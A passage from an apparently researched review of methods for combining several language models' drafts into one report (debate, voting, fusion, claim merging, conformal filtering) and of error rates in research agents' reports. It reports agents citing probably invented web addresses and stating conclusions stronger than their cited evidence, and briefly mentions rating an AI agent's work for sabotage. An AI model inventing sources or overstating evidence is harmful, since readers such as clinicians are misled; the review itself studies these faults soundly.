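| Right before discussion | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 59.8 |
| 80 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 73.5 |

The two effects balance when 18.9/(18.9 + 12.9), or about 59%, of the answers are right. At these rates, discussion helps a group that starts below that level and harms one that starts above it. But the rates probably vary with the questions, because models may keep right answers more often when a question is easy. In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, 7.6% of answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, but a vote over nine independent samples did just as well as debating.

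Bertalanič and Fortuna also asked copies of a model to revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. This scored higher than debate in all six combinations of model and test, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. On the academic questions, Qwen reached 66.7% this way and 60.7% through debate, which used almost three times as many tokens. On mathematics, Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading its peers' solutions to the same problem (58.8%). The models were small, and the software cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have removed the steps needed to judge it.

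Discussion also made agreement a worse guide to accuracy. On the academic questions, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, even though the answers after debate were less accurate. If the hospital committee wants to use agreement to decide which claims to check first, it should record the models' answers before they read one another's.

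### Do different models have more to discuss?

Better results for discussion come from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They used three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages averaging seven words for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to reach a consensus. There were four tasks:

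- estimating the number of discs in a jar from each of 14 photographs
- judging whether 100 machine-learning papers deserved acceptance at a conference
- rating records of an AI agent's work for signs of sabotage
- forecasting 44 outcomes at the 2026 football World Cup.

On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate on average than the mean of the group's opening answers. For the jars, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models one another's numbers without letting them discuss also helped, but less. For the World Cup, the average of the consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent ones for 31 of the 44 outcomes.

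Discussion seems to have helped only when the groups mixed different models. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the jar task and part of the paper task with groups of three copies of one model. Discussion among the copies did not clearly improve on averaging their separate answers.

But the best single model beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks: Gemini on the jars and the football, and Claude on the papers. The conversation may therefore have helped by moving the group's answer towards that of its most accurate member. A group of identical copies has no such member. A weighted average might do the same, but the best model changed from task to task.

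The study also didn't match the number of calls, since a group could make up to 30 during its conversation in addition to the three opening answers. When Ferreira and colleagues did match the calls, 80 mixed teams of three models averaged 88.4% with debate and 89.4% with a vote. The type of answer may explain part of the difference. One badly wrong answer may not change the result of a vote, but a badly wrong estimate shifts an average, so discussion has more to correct when models give numbers.

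*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) came to a much more negative conclusion about mixed groups. Five small models drafted answers to 270 questions. The study compared three elaborate ways to choose a draft: ranking them without the models' names, scoring them against several criteria, and staging a debate in which a separate call defended each draft. The simpler alternative was to have GPT-4o read all five drafts and pick one. This simple method had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the debate, which used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

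That gap is probably weak evidence about accuracy. GPT-4o both picked the simple method's answer and judged which method had won, so the result partly measures how often GPT-4o agrees with itself. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with only 68.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts. The study gives some reason to doubt that a complicated procedure chooses better than one capable model, but it doesn't test whether discussion improves the models' answers, because they never revised their drafts.

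### Judging only the point where answers diverge

A system can use the models' reasoning without asking them to persuade one another. Yang and colleagues, who recovered right answers that a majority had outvoted, call their system AgentAuditor. It works in four steps:

1. The software splits each solution into short steps.
2. It uses embeddings to merge steps with similar meanings, producing a tree in which solutions share a branch until they diverge.
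3. At each fork, a judging model sees the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch, and picks the better-supported branch.
4. The software follows that branch to the next fork or to a final answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

Suppose two drafts of the drug report give different rates of dizziness because one divided by all patients in the trial and the other by those who completed it. The judging model would only need to compare that step, instead of rereading both drafts. Yang and colleagues also trained the judging model on examples with a right and a wrong branch, so that it would rely less on how many solutions supported each branch.

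The method beat a majority vote in all 16 combinations of four ways of organising groups of models and four benchmarks, by 3.2 points on average and by more than 5 points in three of them. On school mathematics, when the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time. When the majority was right, it kept the right answer 97% of the time. Suppose the majority is right on 84 questions out of 100 and only a minority is right on another ten. At these rates, the method would lose two or three right answers and recover six or seven, a net gain of about four.

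Judging only the forks used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read every solution in full. These figures don't include the tokens used to write the solutions. All the models were small, and the gains were smaller for the stronger ones. With Qwen-7B on school mathematics, the improvement over voting was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

The method may also help less with a report's factual claims. Its gains were smallest on MMLU, at 1 to 2 points. If two drafts only state different rates of liver injury, there may be no reasoning to compare. Like any selector, it can't supply a right answer that no draft contains.

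### Discussion of long texts

Almost all of these tests used short answers. The closest evidence for reports comes from biographies and news summaries, which are much shorter than 20 pages.

Du and colleagues had models write biographies of 524 computer scientists in bullet points. Debate raised the score from 66.0% to 73.8%. They did not compare debate with voting because the texts were hard to match. ChatGPT scored each biography by comparing it with a list of facts and answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the researchers ignored the uncertain cases. They noticed that models tended to drop facts they disagreed on. This can raise claim precision while lowering coverage, and the score would not reflect the loss whenever ChatGPT answered "uncertain" about an omitted fact.

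Ferreira and colleagues repeated the task with biographies of 40 scientists, splitting them into atomic claims and checking each against reference articles. Of the claims that the articles either confirmed or contradicted, 54.6% were correct in biographies from a single call and 55.6% in those written after debate. The figure for nine independent biographies was 64.6%, but it pools the claims from all nine, so it doesn't show that a reader would get a single biography that accurate.

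In Choi and colleagues' test on news summaries, scores stayed almost flat over three rounds of debate. The scores measured how closely the wording matched a reference summary, so they may not have reflected changes in factual accuracy.

Discussing a long report also requires a lot of reading. If five models each write a 10,000-token draft and revise it twice, reading all five drafts each time, they will read about 500,000 tokens in total. Du and colleagues found that models in long debates typically focused on the most recent answers, so the five models may not use all of that text equally well. The committee could reduce both problems by having the models discuss only the passages that conflict, but none of these studies tested this on a long report.

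## How can several long drafts be combined into one?

If the hospital committee's software has requested five drafts of the drug report, it has to turn them into one text. It can pick one draft, use another call to write a new text from all five, or break the drafts into claims and build a report from the claims that appear in enough drafts.

### Selecting one draft

Universal Self-Consistency extends majority voting to texts that never match word for word. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, describe three steps:

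1. Sample several answers to the same request.
2. Put all the answers into one prompt.
3. Ask the model which answer is most consistent with the others, and return that answer unchanged.

In one example, the question called for a list of names and no two answers gave the same list. The model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others. On school mathematics, where software can also count votes, letting Google's PaLM 2-L choose this way was about as accurate (90.2%) as counting (90.4%).

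The gains on longer texts were small. Chen and colleagues had PaLM 2-L write eight summaries of each of a set of government reports and choose the most consistent one. They scored each chosen summary by the words it shared with an expert's. The score was 40.2, compared with 38.5 for a summary picked at random. Asking for the most detailed summary instead raised the score to 42.4, so the measure probably rewards coverage as much as accuracy. On questions that test truthfulness, the share of answers rated truthful rose from 62.9% to 67.7% with PaLM 2-L and from 80.6% to 82.5% with GPT-3.5.

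The method also has trouble with many candidates. Accuracy on school mathematics was lower with sixteen samples than with eight, and summaries of TV episodes stopped improving after five samples. Shuffling the candidates made little difference in Chen and colleagues' tests. But in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024), a model given as many of 50 answers as would fit in the prompt usually picked the first one. Five 20-page drafts could cause a similar problem because they make a very long prompt.

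*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) avoids the joint prompt. It adds a few specially trained tokens to the end of each answer to produce an embedding, then uses the embeddings to select an answer. This saves time, but the result is still one of the original drafts, with any errors and omissions it contains.

### Fusing the drafts with another call

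Mixture-of-Agents is the best-known method for fusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arrange the calls in layers:

1. Several models answer the request independently.
2. The software sends all the answers to each model in the next layer, with an instruction to combine them into one better answer and a warning that some may be biased or wrong.
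3. It repeats step 2 for each further layer.
4. In the last layer, a single model, called the aggregator, writes the final answer.

The standard version used six open-weight models and three layers, so each answer took 13 calls. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with one written by GPT-4. After a correction for length, the judge preferred the fused answers to GPT-4's 65.1% of the time. GPT-4o alone scored 57.5%. Fusing also did much better than having the same aggregator pick one of the answers.

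A model that writes useful drafts can still be poor at combining them. When combining the same six drafts, Qwen1.5-110B scored 61.3% and WizardLM scored 52.9%, even though WizardLM's drafts were the most useful for Qwen to combine.

#### Several models or one model resampled?

Wang and colleagues found that combining drafts from six different models scored higher (61.3%) than combining six drafts from one model (56.7%). *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on the same benchmark. Its method, Self-MoA, combined six drafts from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, and scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixed version.

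The two studies probably disagree because they resampled different models. Li and colleagues note that the 2024 paper doesn't name the model it resampled, and they suspect it was a weaker one. Another table in that paper supports their suspicion, giving 56.7% for drafts from Qwen1.5-110B, exactly the figure for the unnamed model, and 63.8% for drafts from WizardLM. Resampling the best draft writer therefore seems to have beaten the mix in the original study too.

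Li and colleagues then tried about 70 combinations of drafts on each of three tests, covering general knowledge, code and mathematics. The fused answer's accuracy was an estimated 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the drafts' average accuracy, and 1.4 to 2.8 points higher for each standard deviation increase in their diversity. Diversity therefore helps if it doesn't lower the drafts' accuracy too much. Adding a second model of similar accuracy to a fusion of 30 answers from one model raised the score by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

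To use Self-MoA, the committee would have to know which model is best at drug safety. Mixing drafts from several models protects against choosing the wrong model, but it helped little in Li and colleagues' test. Across three pooled tasks, each with a different best model, the best mix scored only 0.35 points higher than repeated samples from the model that was best overall.

These scores measure either which answers a judge preferred or how accurate short answers were. Wang and colleagues' fused answers also scored higher for factuality and completeness on a test called FLASK, though they were slightly wordier. Neither study counted the false claims in a long report.

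#### Fusing when the drafts don't fit

Five 20-page drafts may be too long for one call to fuse well. Li and colleagues tested fusing a few answers, then fusing the result with the next few until all were included. They repeated the current result several times in each prompt so that the aggregator would give it more weight. This worked at least as well as fusing everything at once, but the answers were short. In a long report, each round of rewriting could lose a true claim or introduce a false one.

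#### Fusion as a product

Perplexity's Model Council, released in February 2026, resembles Mixture-of-Agents with a single round of drafts. Its combined answer also shows where the three models agree and differ, which fusion can otherwise hide. For example, if two drafts give the rate of dizziness as 2.1% and the third gives 21%, readers of a fused report that gives only 2.1% can't see that the drafts disagreed. The studies of Mixture-of-Agents used older models and didn't test products like Model Council, so they don't show how accurate these products' combined answers are.

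### Merging claim by claim

Atomic Self-Consistency, the method Thirukovalluru and colleagues proposed, counts how many drafts support each claim before writing the final text:

1. Sample many drafts from one model. They used 50.
2. Split each draft into small statements. To save money, they used whole sentences instead of true atomic claims.
3. Turn each sentence into an embedding and group sentences with similar meanings.
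4. Discard groups with fewer sentences than a chosen threshold.
5. Take the longest sentence from each remaining group and ask the model to combine these sentences into one answer.

For questions whose answer is a list, the method groups items by spelling and returns the surviving items directly. The table shows precision and coverage, in percent, for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 such questions.

| Method | Items per answer | Precision | Coverage |
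|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 5.2 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| One draft, without its poorly supported items | 3.6 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| The most consistent of 50 drafts | 9.0 | 20.7 | 19.2 |
| Items merged from 50 drafts, kept if well supported | 7.1 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Items merged from 50 drafts, kept if a retrieved passage supports them | 40.8 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

Merging by support improved both precision and coverage over a single draft, while filtering a single draft raised precision but lowered coverage. The method in the last row used a Wikipedia search instead of vote counts, accepting an item if a model judged that at least one of five retrieved passages supported it. This accepted so many items that precision fell well below that of a single draft.

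Counting votes mattered less on a set of ambiguous factual questions with paragraph-length answers. One draft contained 37.1% of the expected facts, the most consistent draft 39.1% and the merged answer 44.1%. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues chose groups at random, regardless of size, the merged answer still contained 42.6%. So about four fifths of the improvement over one draft came from drawing on many drafts, and the rest from favouring recurring claims. This measure doesn't penalise false statements, so it would miss much of the benefit of filtering.

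The method also left out many correct items. On the list questions, keeping every correct item from the 50 drafts would have given 40.1% coverage, about twice the actual figure. Keeping every correct item from just five drafts would have given 24.5%.

The same idea works with facts taken from source documents. *HLTCOE at TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Yang, Lawrie and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of system entered in a contest to write English reports from Chinese, Persian and Russian news. One retrieved documents and had a model summarise them. The other had GPT-4o extract facts from each document, group them into 20 distinct facts, and print each one as a sentence citing its source documents.

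The grouped facts covered 30% to 34% of what the judges expected, while the summaries covered 18% to 26%. The summaries' citations were slightly more accurate in Chinese and Persian. The contest scored sentences one by one, so a disjointed list of facts lost no points for being hard to read. The two systems also searched for documents differently. Yang, Lawrie and colleagues built another system that checked and merged reports from GPT-4o and Claude, but the published scores don't measure the effect of merging separately.

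### A worked example with five drafts

Suppose each draft of the drug report includes each of 100 true claims with probability 0.6. It also includes each of 100 idiosyncratic errors with probability 0.1, and each of five shared errors, such as the outdated claim about pregnancy, with probability 0.6. All the appearances are independent.

On average, a draft then contains 60 true claims, ten errors found only in that draft and three errors shared with other drafts, so its claim precision is 60/73, or 82%.

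Now suppose the software keeps a claim if at least three of the five drafts contain it. A claim that appears with probability p passes this test with probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is 68.3% when p = 0.6 and 0.86% when p = 0.1. The table gives the average number of claims kept under each possible rule, assuming the software matches claims perfectly.

| Rule | True claims | Idiosyncratic errors | Shared errors | Claim precision |
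|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, no merging | 60 | 10 | 3 | 82% |
| In at least one of five drafts | 99 | 41 | 4.9 | 68% |
| In at least two | 91 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 88% |
| In at least three | 68 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 94% |
| In at least four | 34 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 95% |
| In all five | 8 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 95% |

Requiring a claim to appear in three drafts gives the committee more true claims than a single draft and a third as many errors. About four fifths of the remaining errors are shared. Requiring only two drafts gives 31 more true claims than a single draft, with roughly as many errors, so the right rule depends on whether the committee is more worried about omissions or false statements.

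No rule can raise precision much above 95.2% (100/105), because the shared errors appear as often as the true claims and any threshold keeps the same fraction of both. More drafts improve coverage, however. With 25 drafts and a threshold of nine, the software would keep more than 99 of the 100 true claims and almost no idiosyncratic errors, but also practically all five shared errors.

Selecting a single draft helps much less. Even an oracle selector that always picked the draft with the most true claims would get only about 66 true claims, along with the usual 13 errors. The five drafts are of similar quality because chance differences largely average out over many independent claims. Real drafts probably differ more because errors cluster, so selection would help more.

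### Where matching fails

The example assumes that the software always recognises the same claim in different drafts. If paraphrasing makes it miss one appearance in five, a claim's chance of being counted in a draft falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The three-draft rule then keeps only about 46 true claims instead of 68. Precision stays at about 94%, so measuring only precision wouldn't reveal the loss.

Software can also match claims that mean different things. "Safe in pregnancy" and "safe in the last three months of pregnancy" are worded similarly but give different medical advice. If two drafts make the first claim and one makes the second, grouping them gives one statement three votes even though not all three drafts made it.

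Atomic Self-Consistency makes this problem worse by keeping the longest sentence in each group. Suppose four drafts state that the label warns of liver injury, and a fifth adds that the injury occurred in 30% of patients. The fifth draft's sentence is the longest, so the final report includes the 30% figure as if all five drafts supported it, when only one does. Splitting sentences into truly atomic claims would prevent this but would require many more calls.

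Vote counting also can't distinguish a true claim that appears in few drafts from a one-off error. If a true claim about a heart rhythm disorder has a 10% chance of appearing in each draft, the three-draft rule keeps it less than 1% of the time. Thirukovalluru and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by accepting claims with strong support and having the model verify those with weak support instead of deleting them. For the drug report, the committee could look up the heart rhythm claim in the trial publication.

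#### What the final writer adds

After the software has chosen the claims, a model still has to turn them into readable prose, and it may add claims that received no votes. Atomic Self-Consistency, for example, prompts the model to remove irrelevant sentences, combine the relevant ones, and then "add any missing details".

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a rewriter adds material when told not to. In the study, GPT-5 revised answers by removing or softening unreliable content, with instructions to add nothing. Of 1,000 revised answers checked, 96% were fully supported by the original answer and the reasoning behind it. GPT-5 also did the checking, so it may have missed some of its own additions. If a long report needed 30 such rewrites and each had an independent 4% chance of an addition, the chance of at least one addition would be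 71%.

Luo and colleagues made these rewrites to train models to filter their own claims in a single call. The trained model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes its answer mainly from the reliable steps. On five tests of long answers, the average score on a measure like F1@K rose from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1-8B. Models that could only answer in full or decline scored much lower than the original models, because declining also discards true claims. The method needs no extra drafts, but developers have to train the model. The main comparison didn't include merging several drafts.

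### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

A threshold of three drafts out of five is arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases, so that the result meets a chosen reliability target. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, apply it to the claims in a long answer. The basic procedure has four steps:

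1. Collect answers to past requests, split them into claims and label each claim true or false.
2. Give each claim an uncertainty score. Theirs came from the probabilities the model had assigned to its tokens.
3. For each past answer, record the lowest uncertainty score among its false claims. A filter has to cut off below that score to remove every error from the answer.
4. Choose a cutoff that would have removed every error from enough of the past answers, and delete any claim in the new answer that scores above it.

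With 99 past answers and a target of 80%, the software sorts the recorded scores from lowest to highest and uses the 20th as the cutoff. If the new answer resembles the past ones, the lowest score among its false claims is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in that order. In 80 of those positions, it is above the cutoff and the filter removes every false claim, so the filtered answer has an 80% chance of being free of errors.

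This is a stronger guarantee than 80% claim precision because it covers all the surviving claims in an answer together. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new request is like another draw from the same source as the past requests, so its place in the sequence carries no information. A cutoff based on reports about long-established drugs might fail for a new gene therapy, or after the committee switches to a different model.

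The guarantee also holds only on average over requests. With one cutoff for eight topics, answers from Mistral 7B were free of errors 86% of the time for inventions but 73% for landmarks. Rubashevskii and colleagues narrowed the gap to 81% and 79% by training a small network to adjust the cutoff to each request. GPT-4o decided which claims were true, so the guarantee concerns what GPT-4o would accept, and the researchers compared its labels with human judgments on only 40 claims.

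To reach the 80% target, the filter deleted 82% of the correct claims from Mistral 7B's answers and 81% from Gemma 3 12B's, leaving an average of four or five claims per answer. Both models are small, and a better uncertainty score would keep more of the correct claims.

The committee could replace the uncertainty score with the number of drafts that contain a claim, but errors shared between drafts would make this filter unreliable. In the five-draft example, each shared error has a 7.8% chance of appearing in all five drafts. Even keeping only the claims found in all five would therefore give an error-free report just 67% of the time, and reaching 80% would require deleting the whole report.

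### Errors that are both consistent and confident

Counting how many drafts agree and reading token probabilities detect different errors. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts a model's errors into four types, based on whether the model repeats the same wrong answer and whether it assigns that answer a high probability.

| Type | Same wrong answer each time? | High token probability? | What can detect it |
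|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | Yes | Comparing samples, or a judge |
| Entrenched | Yes | Yes | Only a judge from another provider |
| Confabulation | No | No | Comparing samples, token probabilities or a judge |
| Knotted | Yes | No | Token probabilities, or a judge |

The outdated pregnancy claim would be Entrenched if the model stated it confidently in draft after draft. Merging by votes would then keep it, and so would a conformal filter that relies on token probabilities. A judge model from another company might catch it, unless that model had learned the same claim.

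Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five samples per question. Confabulation was the most common type for questions about obscure people and things, at 38% to 50% of answers. But 30% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of Gemini's showed the Entrenched pattern. Chauhan suggests that these models sometimes fall back on the most common answer to a type of question, such as "politician" when asked for an unknown person's occupation, and repeat it with confidence.

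The models did worst on questions that have no answer, making up a confident reply 88% to 93% of the time. Agreement, token probabilities and judges were all little better than chance at detecting these replies. Chauhan classified most of them as Entrenched. That label is poorly supported for GPT-4o and Gemini, because the consistency measure gave every question the same score. It is better supported for Llama, at 62%.

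All these tests used short answers. For a long report, Chauhan proposes classifying each claim separately, using the share of drafts that contain it and the probability of the words that express it. This would require recognizing the same claim when drafts word it differently and deciding which words' probabilities reflect the model's confidence in the claim. Chauhan doesn't solve either problem.

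## What errors do the reports of current research agents contain?

Comparing drafts can expose an error only if some of them don't contain it. The hospital committee therefore needs to know which errors real reports contain and how they arise. Most of the evidence comes from tests of research agents.

### How a research agent makes a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe a simple agent that can search, open a page or stop. It works roughly like this:

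1. The agent sends a query to a search engine, which returns titles, web addresses and short extracts called snippets.
2. The agent either opens a page to get its full text or relies on the snippet.
3. It adds what it has found to its notes and searches again, until it decides to stop.
4. A model writes the report from the notes and adds citations.

Errors can enter at every step. In the drug report, they might include:

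- a false claim, such as a dizziness rate of 21% when the trial found 2.1%
- a citation that doesn't support its claim, such as a link to the drug's label for a kidney risk that the label doesn't mention (the risk may still be real)
- a dead or invented reference, such as a web address that never existed
- a lost qualification, such as calling the drug safe for all adults when the trial excluded people over 75
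- an omission, such as leaving out a fatal side effect
- a contradiction between sections, such as a maximum dose in one chapter and a higher recommended dose in another
- a weak inference, such as blaming the drug for heart attacks because its users, who are older, have more of them.

### What expert checklists measure

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, tested research agents on 100 tasks in ten domains, including medicine, law and finance. The tasks came from difficult requests that Perplexity's users made in September and October 2025. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, averaging 39 criteria, and Gemini 3 Pro checked each report against these criteria. A report earns points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for faults, including up to 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. The score is the report's points as a percentage of the most it could earn.

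| System | Factual accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 57.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.8 |

All four systems scored highest on presentation, so a polished report is no guarantee of accurate content.

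The factual accuracy score is closer to a measure of coverage than of the share of claims that are true, so a score of 67.9% doesn't mean that 32% of the claims were false. In an average checklist, 20.1 of the 20.5 accuracy criteria give points for stating a particular fact correctly. If the drug report leaves out the rate of liver injury, it loses the same points as if it had given the wrong rate. A false claim that no criterion mentions doesn't lower the score. Similarly, the citation score mainly measures whether a report cites the right primary sources, and the checklist can't confirm that every citation supports its claim.

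The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems stayed in the same order across judges, and *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable, but OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with Gemini as the judge and lost to it by nine with Claude Sonnet. Perplexity's first place also calls for some caution because the company built the test, although it chose requests that its users had seemed unhappy with.

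Newer models score higher, but it is hard to tell how much they have improved. Steel.dev's unofficial table of results lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4% in Anthropic's own test. It lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% from Anthropic, with a Claude model as judge, and at 58.8% from the company OpenRouter, with a Gemini model as judge.

Reports can also make accurate claims but cite them poorly. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source agents and found that two had citation scores near zero, mainly because they rarely tied a claim to a specific source. One of those two, Tongyi Deep Research, still scored higher for factuality (55.1) than LangChain's agent running GPT-5 (44.6). The committee would struggle to check a report like Tongyi's, even where its claims were true.

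### Links that lead nowhere

Software can test whether a web address works without relying on a model's judgment. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025 that had each answered up to 100 research questions. If an address returned an error, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and otherwise as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed.

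| System | Addresses tested | Not working | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Gemini's research agent cited 113 web addresses per question, and about 15 of those in a typical report were probably invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question, of which between one and two were probably invented.

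Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent web addresses more often than models that simply search before answering (10.7% against 4.8%). That difference comes from Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of the research agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

Rao and colleagues call their "probably invented" rates conservative, partly because they didn't count a page as a failure if it blocked their software. But the rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would look invented.

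The share of broken addresses also varied by subject. In a second test with 168,021 addresses from newer models, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses in healthcare and medicine didn't work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. GPT-5.1's share in healthcare and medicine was 7.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5.3%.

Broken links are probably the easiest error in a report to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that checks whether a link works. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions and replace any broken links. The share of links that were broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

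These final figures are probably a little too low. The study reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which can't be right if only 0.6% failed. The program also couldn't classify about 10% to 20% of addresses, though most of those in a sample led to real pages. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were bad.

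A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. The program doesn't read the page, so it would accept a link to the drug company's home page as a source for the rate of liver injury.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Suppose three trials find that the drug prevents strokes and two find no effect. A report that cites all five and concludes "the drug prevents strokes" has real sources, and some of them support the claim, but the conclusion hides the disagreement. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A smoothed claim meets three conditions:

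- It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
- The claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies.

Research agents' reports commonly contain three kinds of error. An agent may combine separate findings into a claim that nobody tested, for example that a drug is safe to take with aspirin and a statin together, when each trial tested it with only one of them. It may overgeneralize a result, for example by applying a finding about adults under 65 to all patients. Or it may present an open question as settled by using words such as "proves".

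To measure smoothing, a model extracted each report's main conclusions. One call then searched every cited document for evidence that supported a conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model grouped this evidence by topic and scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and a score of 4 or more as severe. The table gives the results for up to 65 research questions per system.

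| System | Material | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open-source agent) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open-source agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact rates are uncertain because a model did the scoring. Two people independently scored 73 of the claims, and one of them gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the model had scored that high. But the two people disagreed with each other about as often as the model disagreed with one of them, so the disagreement is partly because smoothing is hard to judge.

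Smoothing may happen partly because agents rarely read the pages they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two thirds of their reports, neither model opened any page. Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters (about 100 words). A snippet from a drug trial might give the main result but omit which patients the trial excluded.

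The researchers tested this explanation by giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions with material smoothing.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

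Telling a model to be careful works much better when it also has the full documents. The scoring model might just have preferred more cautious wording, but a separate test using an expert-written checklist provides some evidence against this. Revising with the full documents raised checklist scores by 4.1 points for Luna and 9.7 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 points without them.

Even so, a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions had material smoothing when it was given the documents and instructions. The method also compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites. If an agent never finds the two trials that showed no effect, its claim about strokes can get a perfect score.

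### Ignored conflicts, filled gaps and forgotten instructions

Yu and colleagues examined each report and the steps that led to it. They ran two research agents on 100 questions each and had GPT-5 look for three errors: ignoring a conflict between sources, filling a gap with unsupported material, and drifting away from the user's instructions. They had derived these categories by reading a sample of the agents' logs.

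| Error | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a conflict or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Contained unsupported material | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the instructions | 51 | 7 |
| None of the three | 44 | 13 |

The numbers are for whole reports, so a report with one unsupported sentence counts the same as one with 20. GPT-5 also graded reports that it had written, which may have made Open Deep Research look better. Because the two agents used different models, the difference between their results could come from the model or the software around it.

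Nine of the ten Open Deep Research reports that ignored a conflict also contained unsupported material, compared with 25 of all 100. For Step Deep Research, the share was about the same whether counted among the reports that ignored a conflict (18 of 23, or 78%) or among all its reports (80%), though Yu and colleagues warn that the two errors compound each other in that system.

The study also looked at how omissions might arise, using agents that searched for short answers. In one test, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early on 75 of 100 questions. It still answered 41 of the 100 correctly, so stopping early doesn't always make a short answer wrong. Stopping early could do more harm in a safety report, where the committee wants to know every serious side effect.

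### Good ratings with poor support

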